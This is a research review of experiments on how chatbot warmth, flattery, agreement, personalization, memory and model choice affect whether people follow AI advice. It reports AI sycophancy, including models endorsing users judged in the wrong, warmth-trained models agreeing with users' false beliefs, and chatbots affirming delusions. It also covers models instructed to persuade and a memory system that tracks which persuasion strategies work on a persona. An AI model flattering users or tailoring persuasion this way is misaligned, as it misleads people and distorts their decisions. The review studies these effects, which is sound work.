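Researchers don't always separate warmth, flattery and agreement. Some count praise as part of warmth, and sycophancy can involve praise, agreement or both. Telling a user they did nothing wrong is not sycophantic if it is true. Because of these overlaps, it helps to check what each experiment changed.

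### Greetings, praise and emojis

The flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues isolates the effect of tone fairly well, because the assistant made the same arguments in every version. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, which would leave a fictional city with less money for other public services. They also rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

They then talked with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant did not tell participants what to decide, and the researchers did not tell it what each participant had decided. Participants then made the decision and gave the rating again. The researchers counted a switch to rejecting the budget as following the assistant's advice.

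The researchers randomly varied two aspects of the assistant's style. The warm version opened with a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis. The tailored version said it would explain the issue using the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. The table shows the results for each combination.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Switched to rejecting the budget (% of those who first approved it) |
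|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 | 60 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 | 58 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56 |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth made it about 7.7 points less persuasive (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3), and adding only tailoring made it about 7.6 points less so. Adding both did not make it detectably less persuasive.

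These comparisons all depend on the 102 people who talked with the neutral, untailored assistant. If they were unusually easy to persuade, warmth and tailoring would each appear to reduce persuasion, and combining them would appear to restore it. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth changed persuasion by −1.9 points (interval −6.5 to 2.8). The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that warmth makes an assistant less persuasive, but it is stronger evidence that this kind of warmth doesn't make it much more persuasive.

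The effect on decisions is less certain. Among people who first approved the budget, 57% switched after talking with an assistant, whether it was warm or neutral. But the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −11 to 11 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 4-point gain from personalization in the UK advice trial.

The assistant itself probably had a large influence in every version. Only 9.5% of people who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so wavering alone does not explain the switches to rejection. However, the study had no group without an assistant, so we don't know exactly how many people would have switched anyway.

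Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons why warmth might backfire, but did not test them. Praise may reveal that the assistant is trying to persuade, and emojis can make a writer seem less competent in a formal setting. People who want an accurate answer may also prefer an adviser who seems competent but cold.

However, people rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with a friendlier one. It also didn't test sympathy or attentiveness, which may matter more to someone going through a breakup than to someone judging a flood budget.

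### A conversational style and false health claims

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational style made false information more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 477 people believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

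This seems to conflict with the flood-budget result, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Yazan and colleagues | Liao and Sundar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge a fictional budget after reading an expert assessment | Ask a health assistant one question |
| Style varied | Greetings with praise, and emojis | How conversational the assistant was |
| Content | Opinions with no correct answer | False health claims |
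| Outcome | Change in confidence in the experts, and a decision | Rating of credibility |

Differences in what the studies measured explain only part of the conflict between their results. A style might raise credibility without changing decisions, but Yazan and colleagues also measured trust in the assistant, and warmth did not detectably change that either.

The kind of style probably matters more. Sundar says a conversational answer seems tailored because it responds so specifically to the person's question. He and Liao found that such answers weakened people's assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Opening with "Great question" may not have the same effect, particularly when the neutral assistant is already conversational. Participants in the flood experiment had also just read an opposing assessment from experts, while someone asking about ginger could compare the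 answer only with their own knowledge.

Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to verify the information. Nearly half of them used it, and trust fell only among those who did. An icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust on its own.

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a smaller experiment, tested a more caring kind of warmth. In it, 108 people judged four moral dilemmas before and after receiving AI advice, which they could discuss with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot expressed sympathy, with phrases like "That sounds like a really difficult position to be in." The experiment found no detectable difference in how much weight people gave the advice with this version and with a neutral one. But people hardly noticed any difference in warmth between the chatbots, so this was a weak test.

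In an exploratory analysis, Oleksa found that people who were unsure of their first judgment followed the warm chatbot's advice more than the neutral chatbot's. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which warmth increased acceptance of AI answers mainly when people were uncertain. If this pattern is real, average effects could hide warmth's influence on the people who most need advice. A larger experiment designed to test the pattern is needed.

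### Agreement about personal conflicts

The best evidence that agreement matters more than tone comes from Cheng and colleagues, who varied the two separately. They adapted four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, forum users had decided the person was in the wrong. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being that person and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

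A second experiment used only the neutral replies, but researchers told some of the 801 participants that a human had written them. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect, on seven-point scales, of receiving agreement instead of criticism.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right (points) | Willingness to repair the relationship (points) |
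|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, two tones | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, two sources | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In all three experiments, agreement made people feel more justified and less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behavior. A warm tone had no detectable effect on either outcome. The estimate for agreement in the first experiment was accurate to within about 0.3 points, and the comparison of tones was probably about as precise. A warm tone could therefore have a small effect, but almost certainly not one as large as agreement's.

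Telling people that a human had written the reply didn't change how strongly agreement affected them either, even though it made them trust the reply more. As with the moral advice labeled as ChatGPT's or a philosopher's, the recommendation mattered more than its apparent author.

Most of these outcomes are feelings and intentions, but participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of people who received criticism apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who received agreement. Writing such a letter in a study is easier than apologizing in person, but it takes more effort than marking a rating scale.

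The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firmer views about them. It is also harder to say whether those effects were harmful, because nobody knew who was in the right. Some participants may have owed no apology, and a chatbot that told them so may have given good advice. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers had the forum's verdict as a standard, though it reflects the norms of one online community.

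People rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and, in the two experiments without source labels, were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar questions. HealthDay reports that they were equally likely to describe agreeing and critical chatbots as objective, so users might mistake a chatbot's agreement for an impartial judgment.

This kind of agreement was also common among ordinary chatbots. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on forum posts whose posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases.

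### Chatbots that disagree

Hall and Hart (2026) compared a validating chatbot and a challenging one with a popular model in its default state. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that the 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of the three. Those who talked with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default model had about the same effects as the validating chatbot.

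Hall and Hart interpret the longer messages as a sign that people were thinking harder, but people might also write more to defend themselves. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, so it can't show whether being challenged helped them.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. They also argued back less, using words like "but" and "however" less often. Tomaino explains that arguing makes people come up with more reasons for the view they already hold, which can strengthen it.

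People apparently saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought it couldn't be persuaded. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when people received a single message and could not reply. If this applies to personal advice, a chatbot may meet less resistance than a friend would when it challenges the man about his brother. But Tomaino's participants were talking with an AI instructed to change their minds, so the result may not hold when people ask for help.

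PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In contrast, people considered Cheng and colleagues' chatbots equally objective whether or not the chatbots agreed with them. One reason may be that the critical chatbot in that study had instructions to stay polite, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* explains.

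The third experiment that PsyPost describes helps to separate the effects of agreement and validation. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting facts one-sidedly, while people enjoyed talking with them mainly because of the validation. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. So telling the man that he is thoughtful may please him without affecting his judgment much, but listing good reasons for staying at home and leaving out his brother's feelings may convince him that he did nothing wrong.

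Developers can make chatbots less agreeable with fairly simple instructions, at least in simulations. Lee describes a study by two Georgia Tech researchers who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies affirming the delusions by 73.8%. Real users may prefer a more agreeable chatbot.

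### Plans that people already had

A chatbot that agrees with someone can affect what they do without changing their mind. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot they plan to end a relationship, and 40 of them would do so within a month without the conversation. The table shows what might happen if the chatbot agrees with the plan, and if it advises them to stay.

| Conversation | People who end the relationship | Uptake of the advice (%) | Influence on ending it (points) |
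|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Chatbot agrees with the plan | 55 | 55 | +15 |
| Chatbot advises staying | 25 | 75 | −15 |

Both chatbots have the same influence. But a researcher who counts how many people change their plans will miss all of the agreeable chatbot's effect, because everyone already planned to leave. Uptake makes the chatbot that advises staying look more influential, although 60 people would have stayed without its advice.

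Soll and colleagues found that agreement can raise people's confidence without changing their estimates. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026) reports the same kind of effect with moral dilemmas. Sycophantic replies made participants more confident in their decisions but less open-minded. They felt supported but found the conversations unproductive. With only 31 participants, the study is suggestive at best.

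Cheng and colleagues could detect an effect on views that people already held because they randomized the replies and compared the groups afterwards. However, their experiments correspond only to the last two rows of the table. If agreement produces 55 breakups and criticism produces 25, the difference is 30. Without a group that had no conversation, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from agreement strengthening the plan and how much from criticism weakening it.

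They also had no neutral replies, but adding them would not have solved the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. When someone has explained a plan and the reasons for it, a chatbot that raises no objection may seem to support the plan.

Surveys also have difficulty showing whether advice changed what people did. Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 449 people had recently used AI for mental health or counseling. Of these, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, on the AI's advice. The advice may have changed some people's plans, kept others from dropping theirs, and made no difference to the rest. The correlation between flattery and following advice in the UK trial is similarly ambiguous, because a chatbot that praises a plan may be recommending what the person already intends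 to do.

### Training a model to be warmer

Even if warmth doesn't make people more likely to follow advice, training a model to be warm can make the advice worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on these replies and tested the models on questions with known answers.

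The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on trivia, and 7.4 on average. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the questions. Warm models also agreed more often with users who were wrong. The gap in error rates grew to 11 points when a user added a false belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when a user expressed sadness.

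Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, so the warm models' extra errors didn't come from additional training in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. Shorter answers explained little of the increase in errors. Instructing models to be warm, without training them to be, also raised errors, though less consistently.

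The experiment shows that a developer who changes only a model's tone may also get more agreement and more errors. It doesn't show that warmth has to reduce accuracy, because the researchers trained the models for warmth without also rewarding accuracy. The models are also now old, and the questions had correct answers, unlike much personal advice.

Suppose that 100 people each ask a chatbot one question, that 20 of the answers are wrong, and that 75% of people act on the answer they get, whether it is right or wrong. Then 15 people act on wrong advice. If warmth training raises the number of wrong answers to 27.4 and uptake stays at 75%, about 20.6 people act on wrong advice. If warmth training instead added no errors but persuaded everyone to act, the number would be slightly lower, at 20.

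Experiments like the one on the flood budget can't detect this harm, because they keep the arguments the same in every version.

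## Personalization and memory

A nurse who works nights asks a chatbot how to get fitter. A generic answer might be "Go for a run three evenings a week." Personalization means adapting the answer to what the model knows about her, which it can do in at least four ways:

| Practice | Reply |
|---|---|
| Fitting the recommendation to her circumstances | "Swim on your way home twice a week. The pool by the hospital opens just as your shift ends." |
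| Using familiar examples | "Go for a run three evenings a week. Exercise is like an antibiotic, because regular doses matter more than big ones." |
| Matching her personality or politics | "Go for a run three evenings a week. You're competitive, so try to beat your own time." |
| Remembering earlier conversations | "Go for a run three evenings a week. You told me in March that the stairs at work leave you breathless." |

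Only the first reply recommends something different. The nurse works in the evenings, so rewording the advice won't make the run possible. Suppose 100 people receive the generic advice, 40 can't carry it out, and 75% of the other 60 follow it, so 45 people act. If the chatbot gave each person feasible advice and they were only as willing as before, 75 would act. The other three practices could at most persuade the 60 people who are able to run.

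Fitting the recommendation to the user can therefore raise uptake by making the advice better. The other practices can only change how people receive the advice, so they could raise uptake of bad advice just as easily. Memory can also help a chatbot fit its advice, for example by recalling the nurse's shifts and suggesting the swim, but she could get the same benefit by mentioning her shifts in the question.

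Experiments rarely separate these practices. In the UK trial, personalization raised reported uptake by about 4 points. The model could have used people's details in any of the first three ways, although Luettgau and colleagues suspect that better fit explains the gain. The flood-budget experiment tested familiar examples more directly, and its assistant was no more persuasive when it drew analogies from people's backgrounds.

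### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed trial of personalized advice over several days. It reports on 992 people who first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. Each person then had five daily conversations with a chatbot about relationships. These lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

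The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the chatbot. One kept no information between sessions. The memory version received a summary of all the person's earlier sessions, and the survey version received a summary of the questionnaire. After each session, people rated their agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" from 1 to 7. The trial measured intentions and did not check what people later did.

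The table compares the two personalized groups with the group that had no personalization. The last row is calculated from the first and third.

| | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at the first session (points) | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| The same difference as a standardized effect (d) | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Change in the difference per session (points) | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Implied difference at the fifth session (points) | −0.26 | −0.19 |

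Both personalized groups began with weaker intentions to follow the advice than the non-personalized group. Intentions rose in all three groups, and the survey group partly closed the gap. The memory group's intentions also rose faster than the non-personalized group's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The standardized effects look larger than they would by the usual method because Akbulut and colleagues divided each difference by the variation that remained after removing people's tendency to give consistently higher or lower ratings than others. Including that variation would make both effects about a quarter of a standard deviation.

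Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built rapport with it. This can't easily explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had no memories to use in the first session. However, that chatbot had the same general personalization instructions as the survey version, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the early gap.

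The prompts differed in several ways that might matter. Those for the personalized versions included instructions to give very few generic answers, weave in personal details, and match the user's emotional tone. The published prompt for the non-personalized version contained none of these. A chatbot instructed to personalize its answers without any information about the user may give worse advice.

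Two other comparisons avoid most of this problem. At the first session, the memory and survey versions had nearly the same instructions, but only the survey version had any information about the person. Their results differed by 0.05 points, a gap chance could easily produce, so a detailed profile seems to have made little immediate difference.

The second comparison is of how intentions changed over time. From the first session to the fifth, intentions rose about 0.08 points more in the memory group on the seven-point scale (95% interval roughly −0.12 to 0.28). If the effect of the prompt stayed constant, this difference should come from the memories themselves, so four sessions' worth of memories had at most a modest effect on intentions.

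People noticed the personalization, rating the memory version 0.80 points and the survey version 0.94 points more personalized than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale. But personalization didn't detectably change how close they felt to the chatbot, how competent or useful they found it, or how comfortable they were asking it for advice.

### Whether personalization made people less careful

At the end of the trial, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They could earn 10 cents for each use that was physically possible, and $2 more if every use on the list was possible. An assistant offered 20 prepared suggestions, of which ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as extending a Wi-Fi signal. (Some of the "impossible" ones are debatable. A magnetized steel paperclip can serve as a compass needle.)

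Neither personalized group accepted detectably more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalization. The memory group accepted 0.12 more, and the survey group 0.17 more. The memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but it came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the study's many comparisons.

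Taken at face value, memory raised uptake of good suggestions by 4.8 percentage points and of bad ones by 1.2, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. It would be unwise to rely on this result, because everyone saw the same suggestions. The task could only test whether five days with a personalized chatbot make people more accepting of an assistant's ideas in general. Someone who ignores a silly use for a paperclip might still accept bad advice about their marriage if it seems to fit their situation.

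### Repeated use

In the group without personalization, intentions to follow the advice rose by about 0.08 points per session, or 0.3 points from the first day to the fifth. This increase is similar in size to the early gap between the groups, and it suggests that as people get used to a chatbot, they become more willing to act on its advice. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose.

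The topics may explain some of the rise. People described their ideal relationship on the first day and planned a difficult conversation on the fifth. Planning a conversation is more likely to produce advice that a person can act on. No group appears to have received the topics in a different order, so the trial can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the topic.

Over time, people can come to rely on a chatbot more without finding it more helpful. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional topics, while others debated UK policy.

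Helpfulness ratings for the personal conversations fell over the month. Yet on a 100-point scale of reliance, people who had these conversations scored 7.2 points higher than the policy group in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. The reliance score combined acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information, and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Any of the three could have caused the wider gap, so this is only indirect evidence that people become more likely to act on a chatbot's advice as they use it more.

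### Advertisements matched to personality

Some of the strongest claims about personalization come from research on persuasion. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular psychological traits. Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, messages matched to the person did better in 30 of 33 tests, and 20 were statistically significant.

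In one experiment, people chose between an iPhone ad written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". More extraverted people tended to prefer the first. Telling people that an AI had written the ads, or even that it had aimed them at different personalities, didn't detectably change these preferences.

Most of the experiments compared a matching message with a mismatched one, which can make personalization look more useful than it is. Suppose extraverts rate a generic phone ad at 4.0 out of 7, an ad for extraverts at 4.1 and an ad for introverts at 3.5. The matching ad scores 0.6 points higher than the mismatched one, but a company that switched from the generic ad would gain only 0.1.

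*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with appeals written for a particular type of person. Appeals that didn't match the recipient did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while appeals that did match raised more than generic ones in only one.

The last experiment by Matz and colleagues did include generic ads. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad based on their most extreme personality trait. Among people seeing their first ad for a weekend in Rome, those who saw the personalized version said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who saw the generic one, with an interval from roughly $5 to $228. When the same people rated both versions, the gap was $58. For Nike sneakers, personalization had no statistically significant effect on ratings or spending.

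The results for Rome and the sneakers may differ because the Rome ads offered trips that suited their readers. The ad for extraverts promised nightlife and new friends, while the one for disorganized people promised a weekend without schedules. These are different trips, and each person may have wanted the one they read about, whereas the sneaker ads all sold the same shoe.

### Debates with GPT-4

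Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

In the best-known result, debating GPT-4 with access to personal information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debating a human who had no such information. This figure combines the effect of personalization with the effect of debating an AI. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the information itself raised the odds by about 49%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.04, runs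 from about 2% to 117%.

The same personal information did not make the human opponents detectably more persuasive. The researchers also found no meaningful differences in style between GPT-4's personalized and ordinary arguments. They suspect that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive by influencing which issues it raised.

### Small effects in larger experiments

In their experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues randomized personalization as well as the models and strategies. They tested three methods:

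- The model's prompt included the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it.
- The researchers trained models on conversations that included this information, along with details such as age, education and party affiliation.
- A second model, which could see the same information, chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates.

Personalization moved people by an extra 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, averaged over all three methods, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Hackenburg and colleagues report that models without personalization moved people by 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any study.

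Other studies have also found little benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did not find that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts defend an earlier experiment in which tailoring political messages to people's demographic details did not make the messages more persuasive. They suggest that this result may be a lower bound on the effect of personalization, and do not conclude that personalization can't work.

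### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the outcome each study measured. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also used such ratings, for real political ads shown to people who scored differently on openness to experience. People may rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an ad, matching raised its rating but had no statistically significant effect on how much people would pay.

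This and the use of mismatched messages for comparison each explain some of the gap between the results of Matz and colleagues and those of the political experiments. Neither can explain the result of Salvi and colleagues, who measured opinions and compared GPT-4 with access to personal information against GPT-4 without it.

The amount of personal information the models had doesn't explain why personalization had a large effect in one study and very little in others. In their exchange with Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz argued that simple demographic details are too crude and that psychological traits would work better, but Salvi and colleagues found a large effect using six demographic facts. The models in the larger political experiments had people's own reasons for their opinions, which should be at least as useful in an argument, yet they gained very little.

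A chatbot can learn a lot about someone from their messages, so a profile may add little. In the debates with GPT-4, however, the researchers randomly assigned participants a side to argue. The participants' messages therefore revealed less about their real beliefs, which could have made the personal information unusually valuable, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Chance probably matters too, since only 150 people debated the personalized GPT-4 and 150 the ordinary one. Converting the result to a 100-point scale allows comparison with the larger experiments. In a simpler analysis, personalized GPT-4 moved people 9 points further than human opponents did. If personalization accounts for the same share of that lead as in the main analysis, it added about 6 points, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 12.

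The larger experiments' estimate of 0.43 points is just inside that interval, so the two results may not conflict. In a study with 150 people in each group, a measured effect would have to be nearly 6 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 1 or 2 points, the study would find a significant benefit only if chance inflated the estimate to several times that size.

The estimate of about half a point is therefore the most believable one for tailored political arguments, but it is much weaker evidence about personal advice. Fitting the recommendation to the person has the best chance of raising uptake, and a model that has to argue for an assigned position can't do that. A tiny gain in political persuasion is therefore compatible with a 4-point gain in following advice about health or work.

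### What months of memory might do

Many chatbots now keep information from earlier conversations, sometimes for months. One objection to all of these trials is that they gave the model too little information, and that a chatbot with a year of someone's conversations would be far more influential. Salvi et al. and Matz et al. both expect richer personal data to produce stronger effects.

Remembering past conversations could plausibly make a model's advice more likely to be followed. A long history contains facts that people forget to mention, such as a nurse's shifts, her bad knee and the gym membership she never used. It might also show which kinds of advice she has followed. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system for persuasion that records, over a series of conversations spanning years, how receptive a persona seems, which strategies have worked on it and what it has conceded. A chatbot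 could use the same method with a real person, although success with personas wouldn't show that it works on people.

Memory might also encourage people to reveal more. In an exploratory analysis of the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal details people disclosed grew faster in the memory group. If this continued for months, the chatbot would have more and more information it could use to tailor its advice to each person.

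Familiarity from personalization could also make people more trusting. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support, then interviewed them. They identified this familiarity as one source of trust. But the study included only frequent users, and it examined trust, not whether people acted on the AI's advice.

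However, more information doesn't always lead to better personalization. Matz and colleagues originally planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile. In early tests, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of combining them, so they used a single trait. Today's models would probably do better, but a year of conversations is much harder to use well than a list of five traits, because some of it will be out of date and much of it irrelevant to the question.

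The longest relevant experiment found little evidence that memory has a large effect within a month. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. Over four weeks, this had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. They estimated the difference in helpfulness ratings between friendlier and colder chatbots to within about 2 points out of 100, and their estimate for memory was probably about as precise. But these ratings don't measure whether people act on a chatbot's advice, and a month of short chats is much less exposure than a year of ordinary use.

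The five-day trial can't settle the question either. Memory added about 0.02 points per session, plus or minus 0.05, to people's intentions on a seven-point scale. If that trend continued in a straight line for 100 sessions, the total change could be anything from a 3-point fall to a 7-point rise, a range too wide to be informative.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalization, and most of the studies it covers involved a single interaction, such as rating one message.

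In the UK trial, 77.7% of people with a personalized chatbot said they had followed its advice, so even perfect memory could raise reported uptake by only about 22 points. Memory could still affect people's lives more than this figure suggests if they consulted the chatbot more often, or if it persuaded them to do things they would otherwise never have considered.

It is therefore plausible, but untested, that months of memory would have far larger effects. The effect seems likely to exceed the UK trial's 4 points for people who have unusual circumstances and don't explain them. There is much less reason to expect a large effect from a chatbot that only reminds people what they said months earlier.

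A developer could test this by recruiting people who already have a year of stored conversations and randomly assigning each to one of three versions of the chatbot for a month. The first would use memory normally, the second would have no access to it, and the third would use it to choose recommendations but never mention it. The three versions would need otherwise identical instructions, to avoid the problem in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

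If the first and third versions had the same effect, the benefit would come from better-fitting advice. If the first had a larger effect, being remembered would matter in itself. If memory raised uptake from 75% to 90%, a study with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

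## Why some models influence users more than others

People with the same problem may be more likely to act on one chatbot's answer than another's. To find out whether the model causes the difference, researchers have to assign people to models at random. Nearly all the experiments that do this measure political attitudes, and in most of them the researchers told the models to persuade.

### Models told to persuade

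In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In an August 2025 experiment, models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or that the US minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. In November, newer models argued against each person's existing view of these policies.

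The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with a group that had no such conversation. Standard errors are in parentheses, and the true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Experiment and model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| August: Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) |
| August: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) |
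| August: GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) |
| August: Grok 4 | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) |
| November: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 (12.1) | 16.7 (1.4) |
| November: GPT-5 | 15.8 (6.7) | 14.5 (1.4) |
| November: Gemini 3 | 15.2 (10.0) | 13.6 (1.4) |
| November: Grok 4 | 12.0 (7.1) | 10.7 (1.4) |

Anthropic's Claude models came first every time, and xAI's Grok 4 came last in every column but one. Short campaign videos did worse than any of the August models, at 13.5 points on immigration and an estimated 5.9 on the minimum wage.

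Averaged over both issues and both directions of argument, the November effects were 18.7 points (standard error 5.1) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 (2.9) for GPT-5, 14.7 (4.2) for Gemini 3 and 11.8 (3.0) for Grok 4. The standard errors are large mainly because every model's effect varied with the issue and the direction. Claude, for example, moved people by 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. All the models shared this variation, so it matters less for ranking them. On the minimum wage, where the results were more consistent, Claude's lead over Grok was 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. Its lead over GPT-5 was only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

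The ranking also depends on the instructions the models were given. In some conversations, the model was simply instructed to persuade. In others, it was instructed to present facts and evidence, which was the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. The table gives each model's effect with each instruction, in percentage points.

| Experiment and model | Plain | Information | Change |
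|---|---|---|---|
| August: Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| August: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| August: GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| August: Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| November: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| November: GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| November: Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| November: Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

GPT-4.1's drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval: about 1 to 8 points), and GPT-5's drop was larger. The August gains for the other three models were too small to distinguish from chance. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction, so how models rank on persuasiveness depends on the instruction they are given.

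To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 scored unusually high for urging people to act outside the chat, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative. That strategy had the strongest association with attitude change, while citing sources and numbers had almost none. The information instruction may have replaced GPT-5's most effective strategy with a less effective one.

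But nobody randomized the strategies, so agreement may have led to the suggestions. For example, a model may suggest signing a petition only once someone seems to agree. The explanation also concerns GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 may have become less persuasive for some other reason. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more facts make every model more persuasive.

### Models told only to discuss

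Models differed very little in their influence on users in an experiment that didn't tell the models to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 people in the US talk with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, which covered 65 proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

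Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether the models influenced people in a good way. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its views on some proposals, reads balanced material, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its views again. For each of the 65 proposals, the researchers compared the average shift in views after people talked with a model to the average shift in an earlier deliberative poll.

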